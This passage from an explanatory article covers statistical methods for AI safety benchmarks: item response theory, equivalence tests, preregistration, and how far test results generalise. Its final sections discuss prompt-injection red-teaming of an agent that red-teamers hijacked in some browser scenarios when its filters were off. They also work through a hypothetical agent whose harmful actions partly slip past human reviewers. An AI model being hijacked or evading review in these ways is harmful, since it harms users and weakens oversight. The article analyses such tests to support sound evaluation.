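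**Held-out tasks.** Sakib and colleagues tested whether a weakness carries over to new work by forecasting from three settings to a fourth. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, advises testers to hold out the same kind of unit that the claim is about. Holding out random prompts from every task tests a claim about new prompts, but a claim about new tasks requires whole tasks that nobody used to develop the prediction, and a claim about new models requires new model families. For a claim about new models, 400 answers from one model still count as one unit. Testers should also compare the prediction with a simple rule such as "always guess the most common result".

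**Item response theory.** Many school exams use this method, which estimates a property of each question along with the ability of each person. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied it to six safety benchmarks:

P(safe answer) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic curve, θ is the model's overall safety, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. With b = 1 and a = 1, a model with θ = 0 answers safely 27% of the time and one with θ = 2 answers safely 73% of the time. Raising a to 3 changes these rates to 5% and 95%, so the prompt provides much more information about which model is safer.

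Testing a model on only the most informative prompts can save a lot of money. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 prompts, selected separately for each model, were enough to reach an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the full results. The benefit was smaller on other benchmarks, and on HarmBench a random selection did about as well. The short test also reproduces only the ranking on its own benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that safety may not be a single trait, and that the estimates for each prompt apply to the group of models they tested.

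The formula leaves out any interaction between model and task. It gives each model a single θ, so a model with a higher θ has a higher predicted chance of a safe answer on every prompt, and reversals can occur only as noise. Testers therefore need to check for differential item functioning, which occurs when two groups of equal overall ability perform differently on the same prompt. For example, they might match models from two developers by overall safety score and see whether one group fails much more often on a certain prompt. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that researchers had barely begun to do this across model families.

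Matching can be difficult. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares versions of a benchmark in different languages and points out that the language itself affects a model's overall performance, so there is no neutral score to match on. The same difficulty arises if most prompts in a safety test favour one developer's models.

Luo and colleagues instead build the interaction into the formula. They place models and questions on a map and subtract the distance between them:

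log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability + question's easiness − distance

A model is then more likely to answer nearby questions correctly than its overall ability would predict. The map can also show patterns unrelated to the subject of the questions. In one set of 250 questions about following directions, those with the answer "Yes" clustered separately from those with the answer "No". Luo and colleagues then estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better when certain answers were correct. Two models differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but removing this part of their scores moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions.

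**Equivalence tests.** To support a claim of no effect, researchers first choose the largest difference that would not matter. They conclude that two conditions are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. If both conditions have a true failure rate of about 25%, the margin is 2 points and each condition uses separate prompts, the test needs about 8,000 answers per condition for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Using the same prompts in both conditions usually reduces this number.

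Equivalence on average doesn't imply equivalence on each task. ReAct passed Gringras's 2-point test on the pooled results and on three individual benchmarks, but it lowered scores on XSTest and OR-Bench by 5.2 points. The multi-agent scaffold also passed on the pooled results, but individually only on XSTest and OR-Bench. Across the three scaffolds, four of the 12 single-benchmark comparisons passed.

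**Preregistration.** When planning the scaffold study, Gringras listed 29 choices that could affect the conclusions. Gringras later repeated the main comparisons under 18 combinations of three of these choices: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to treat unreadable answers. The grader is another choice to fix in advance, because replacing the AI judge with a search for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Preregistration doesn't make a poor test valid, however, and when Gringras had to replace the unsuitable sycophancy items, it only ensured that readers could see the change.

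### Extending a result to tasks nobody tested

Even a high G supports conclusions only about tasks like the ones in the test. The formula treats the tested tasks as a random sample from a larger set, but testers usually pick tasks because they are available or easy to grade. A G of 0.80 across 16 kinds of office work therefore can't be assumed to hold for tasks involving medical records.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the underlying problem in 1955. If every emerald examined so far is green, the evidence equally fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses disagree about emeralds first examined after that date.

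Reynolds applies this to AI benchmarks under the name projectibility, which concerns whether a particular generalization from observed cases to new ones is justified. Suppose an agent ignores every planted command in a test. It may ignore them in general, or only when they resemble well-known examples. Both descriptions fit the results, and both would still fit if the agent ignored a thousand more commands written in the same style.

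Reynolds lists four kinds of evidence that can justify an extension. For this agent, they might be:

- attacks on a sample of the real work that the company plans to give it;
- deliberate changes to the feature under suspicion, for example new styles of command with the same goal;
- background knowledge about which differences are likely to matter, such as whether the agent can tell a user's message from a web page;
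- repetition with a new kind of work, a new model family or a later period.

Two well-supported results also can't always be combined. Suppose one study finds that an agent takes a harmful action in 10% of attacks, and another finds that human reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions. Together these imply that 1% of attacks get through, but only if reviewers catch this agent's harmful actions at the same rate. If the reviewers in the study caught mostly obvious sabotage and this agent's failures are subtle, they might catch only half, and 5% of attacks would get through. Reynolds gives a real example from legal research. Companies had advertised their AI tools as free of invented content because the tools draw on trusted databases, but a later study found invented content in more than 17% of answers from two of the tools.

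Reynolds recommends deciding in advance which results would support a claim, defeat it, or leave it unresolved. In a constructed example, a law firm will accept errors in at most 3% of memos that an AI tool drafts and a lawyer reviews. For one type of request, 1 of 200 memos has errors, which supports the claim that the tool meets this limit because the 95% upper bound is 2.35%. Two memos with errors would leave the claim unresolved, with an upper bound of 3.11%. For another type of request, 18 of 200 memos have errors, which defeats the claim because even the lower bound is 5.9%. The firm can then use the tool for the first type but not the second, without deciding whether the tool is reliable in general.

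### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Reynolds uses five fields to describe the scope of a claim: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The Decoder's description of Claude Opus 5 as "nearly immune to prompt injections in its own software" doesn't specify most of these, but readers can fill them in from the test results.

| | "Nearly immune to prompt injections in its own software" | Bounded version |
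| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | Opus 5 in Anthropic's software | Opus 5 with auto mode, which filters what it reads and does |
| Population | All prompt injections | Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios |
| Conditions | Not stated | Attacks from professional red-teamers, ten attempts per scenario |
| Outcome | Almost no failures | No scenario with a successful attack |
| Period | Not stated | Tests published in July 2026 |

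As a statement, this becomes:

In tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, professional red-teamers made ten attempts to hijack Claude Opus 5 in each of 129 browser scenarios. They succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios with the filters off, and in none with auto mode on. If the scenarios are a fair sample of their kind, such attacks would succeed in at most 2.3% of similar scenarios with auto mode on (95% upper bound).

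The longer version supports using Opus 5 with auto mode for similar browsing if a company can accept an attack success rate of 3% per scenario. It also shows that the model is not immune without its filters. It doesn't cover auto mode in coding, on unfamiliar kinds of website or against attackers who have studied the filters, so a company that needs to know about those cases would have to test them.
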